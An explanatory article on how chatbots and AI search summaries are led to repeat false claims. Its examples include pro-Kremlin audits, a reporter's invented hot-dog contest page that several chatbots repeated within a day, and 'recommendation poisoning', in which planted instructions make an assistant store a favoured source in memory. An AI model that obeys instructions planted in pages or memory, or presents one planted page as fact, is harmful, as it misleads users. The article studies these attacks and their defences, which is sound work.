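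The chatbots refuted the false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Russia had shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and every chatbot asked why Ukraine had bombed it rejected the premise. NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the narrative in any way. A search engine failed if all the relevant links on its first page gave only false information. On these measures, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines.

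The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's AI Overview refuted most of the narratives, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to refute most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few answers.

NPR would count a search as a success if the page of links contained one accurate article, even if the user never opened it. This test favors search engines, so the chatbots' lead is more convincing than the raw comparison suggests. For the same reason, the summaries may not be worse than a list of links that few people read carefully.

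NPR also found that AI answers linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines did. *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (Euronews, September 2026) reported that chatbots were passing on material from outlets under sanctions, based on work by the press-freedom group RSF. Neither finding measures how often chatbots state falsehoods, because state media can also report true things.

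Google told NPR that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The second objection applies to almost every audit of this kind. The chance that planted text misleads a user who has some question in mind is roughly

P(misled) = P(asks about the false claim) × P(false answer | asks) × P(believes the answer)

Audits estimate how often chatbots repeat a false claim when asked about it, but not how often users ask. At a rate of 33%, chatbots could mislead many people if the claim is popular, or almost nobody if only auditors ask about it. The companies have the records needed to estimate how often users ask, and Alyukov and colleagues recommend that they publish summaries.

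### An invented hot-dog champion

Audits start with false claims that are already online, so the auditor doesn't know which pages a chatbot would have used if those claims weren't there. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, avoided this problem in February 2026 by making up a claim himself.

A reporter published an article entitled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. It described a contest in South Dakota that never happened and ranked him first, followed by other reporters, some of them invented. The article took him about 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

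The speed is strong evidence of retrieval, because the information existed on one page and developers don't normally retrain and release a model within a day of an article's publication. Germain also said the answers repeated the information from his site. The cause of the false answers is therefore much clearer than in the Pravda audits.

Claude may have answered differently because it didn't search, because its search didn't find the page, or because it read the page and rejected it. Only the last would show that it resisted a false claim. NewsGuard's audit found that Claude repeated some pro-Kremlin claims, so its answer about hot dogs shouldn't be taken as evidence that it generally resists planted pages.

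The test is a nearly perfect example of a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures for searches on the topic form a flat line. Before Germain wrote his article, there was no correct ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists for a model to learn, and no other page contradicted his. The answers don't count as flipped in the sense used for the mountain heights, because the chatbots hadn't answered correctly beforehand.

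The hot-dog article shows that a single page can supply an answer where there was none. It provides almost no evidence about whether one page can overturn a well-known fact, because it did not have to outrank accurate pages or change an answer the model could already give. A page claiming that Mont Blanc is 5,100 metres high would have to do both, since a model can usually give the right height unaided.

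Even without knowing that the contest was invented, a chatbot could have warned the user by saying that it had found only one source, on the supposed winner's personal website.

In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a second made-up article, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. The interviewer searched for the topic as they spoke, and Google's AI Overview presented the invented officers as real. The search is a useful repetition of the test by another person, although Germain wrote both false pages.

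Another attempt, by the Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos, failed. She published an article that put herself first in a later hot-dog contest, but an AI tool continued to name Germain as champion. He suspects that search systems favoured his version because his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated the claim. If he is right, even coverage that called the claim false helped to keep it in AI answers, and the topic already had several sources by the time the second article appeared. But the two articles differed in author, website and timing, so one failure can't establish the reason.

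Germain chose a silly subject to avoid misleading anyone about something important. He also told Scientific American that companies were using similar methods on health and finance, including a medical product whose reviews relied on a fake study. He cited research finding that when people asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, it used a list in which a company ranked itself first in about 44% of cases. Many of those lists contain opinions rather than checkable falsehoods, so they are closer to attacks on a model's stance. They probably also affect answers to ordinary customers' questions more often than state propaganda does.

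### Google's rules for AI answers

In May 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policy so that the definition of spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), which reported the change on 15 May, quotes Google as saying that it wanted to make clear that the policy applied to all of Search. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google said the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced.

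The policy deals only with retrieval. If Google removes a false page from its search results, its AI answers should stop drawing on that page, which is a good response to a case like the hot-dog article. But other companies' chatbots may still find the page through a different search service.

Mass-produced planted text would be easier to catch than a single original article on a personal website. The Pravda sites copy and translate articles in huge numbers, and Google's rules already prohibit mass-produced pages and scraped material that add little value for users. Google could act against these sites without deciding whether any article was true or whether its author wanted to influence AI. The new wording covers the single article only if its author is trying to manipulate Search, and an honest mistake may look the same as a deliberate attempt.

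Later answers don't clearly show whether the policy works. If AI Overviews stopped naming Germain as a champion, Google might have penalised his page, corrected that one answer by hand, or found the many articles that called his story a hoax. A fair test would use new pages on new subjects, since the original example has become famous.

Secondhand accounts of new research can make live attacks seem better established than they are. The search-marketing agency Truelogic's post *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* describes a Cornell Tech preprint in which 13 planted words supposedly inserted recommendations into 38% to 51% of research-agent sessions. These figures match those of the WARP study, which measured how often the agents' reports cited an altered page, not how often they adopted its claims. The study made no changes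 to the live web.

### Favoured sources in an assistant's memory

Some assistants store notes about a user between conversations, which gives an attacker another place to plant text. The Verge Today's *Google ai search spam policy* describes "recommendation poisoning", in which an attacker plants instructions for a model to remember a website as an authority. If the assistant stores the instruction, it may favour that site in later conversations, when the original page is no longer in the context.

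The injected instruction in this attack could lead to false answers without dictating any of them. Suppose an assistant has stored a note that a certain hiking blog is the most reliable source on the Alps. When the user later asks for the height of Mont Blanc, the assistant may choose the blog's 5,100 metres over the correct figure on other sites. That day's search results would contain no command for a filter to detect. Greshake and colleagues had already shown with their pirate-accent test that a stored instruction could return in this way.

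Public audits are badly suited to finding false answers caused by instructions planted in an assistant's memory. An auditor who starts with a new account has no stored notes, so the assistant may answer all of the auditor's questions correctly while giving false answers to users whose stored notes have been altered. Those users could check by reading and deleting the notes, if the product lets them, and asking the question again. If the answer is then correct, the notes were probably the cause. Finding a planted instruction on a website would show only that someone had tried the attack. To count successes, a researcher would need to know how many assistants stored the instruction and how many answers it changed.

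### Tracing an answer from outside

An outside auditor can learn more by changing the conditions than by asking more questions. If users can turn search off, the auditor can ask the same question with and without it. A false answer that disappears without search probably came from a retrieved page. One that remains may come from training, but it could be a guess or repeat the question's premise, so the auditor should also ask about made-up claims that have never appeared online. Chatbots may also use stored text from earlier searches, and an outsider can't always confirm that turning search off excludes it.

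Repeated questions are also important. Alyukov and colleagues compared different runs of the same chatbot using Hamming loss, which is

H = (number of prompts on which two runs disagree) / (number of prompts)

The average variation between runs in whether an answer supported a false claim was 3% to 4% for ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2, and 17% for Gemini. Gemini supported false claims in only 13.5% of its answers, so it must often have given a false answer in one run and a different answer to the same prompt in another. NewsGuard's March audit collected one answer per chatbot for each of its 45 prompts, so some results could have changed if NewsGuard had repeated the prompts. Such changes would affect a ranking of chatbots more than an average over all 450 answers.

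Companies can change their products as soon as they see a failed test. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, those questions no longer produced a summary. Google said it had also updated some answers. These changes may protect users who ask the same questions, but they prevent other researchers from repeating the test and don't show whether similar questions still fail.

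Training is the hardest cause to establish from outside. NPR describes a possible sign of it from a recent study in *Nature*, in which models answered the same questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom, and the researchers think state control of the media influenced the answers. A slant across a whole language is more likely to come from training than from one planted page, but Chinese search results could produce a similar slant in a chatbot that uses them. Even if training caused the slant, it would be a change in stance rather than in factual answers, and state control of a country's media is a much larger intervention than a network of copied websites.

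Investigators would need to search the training data for a particular false claim, and compare models trained with and without that text, to establish that the claim came from training. Graf and colleagues could do this because they trained their own small models on an open dataset. The public can't inspect the training data of most commercial chatbots, and nobody outside the company can retrain one without the Pravda articles. Outside auditors can therefore find false answers, and sometimes trace them to a web page, but they can't determine whether the answers came from training.
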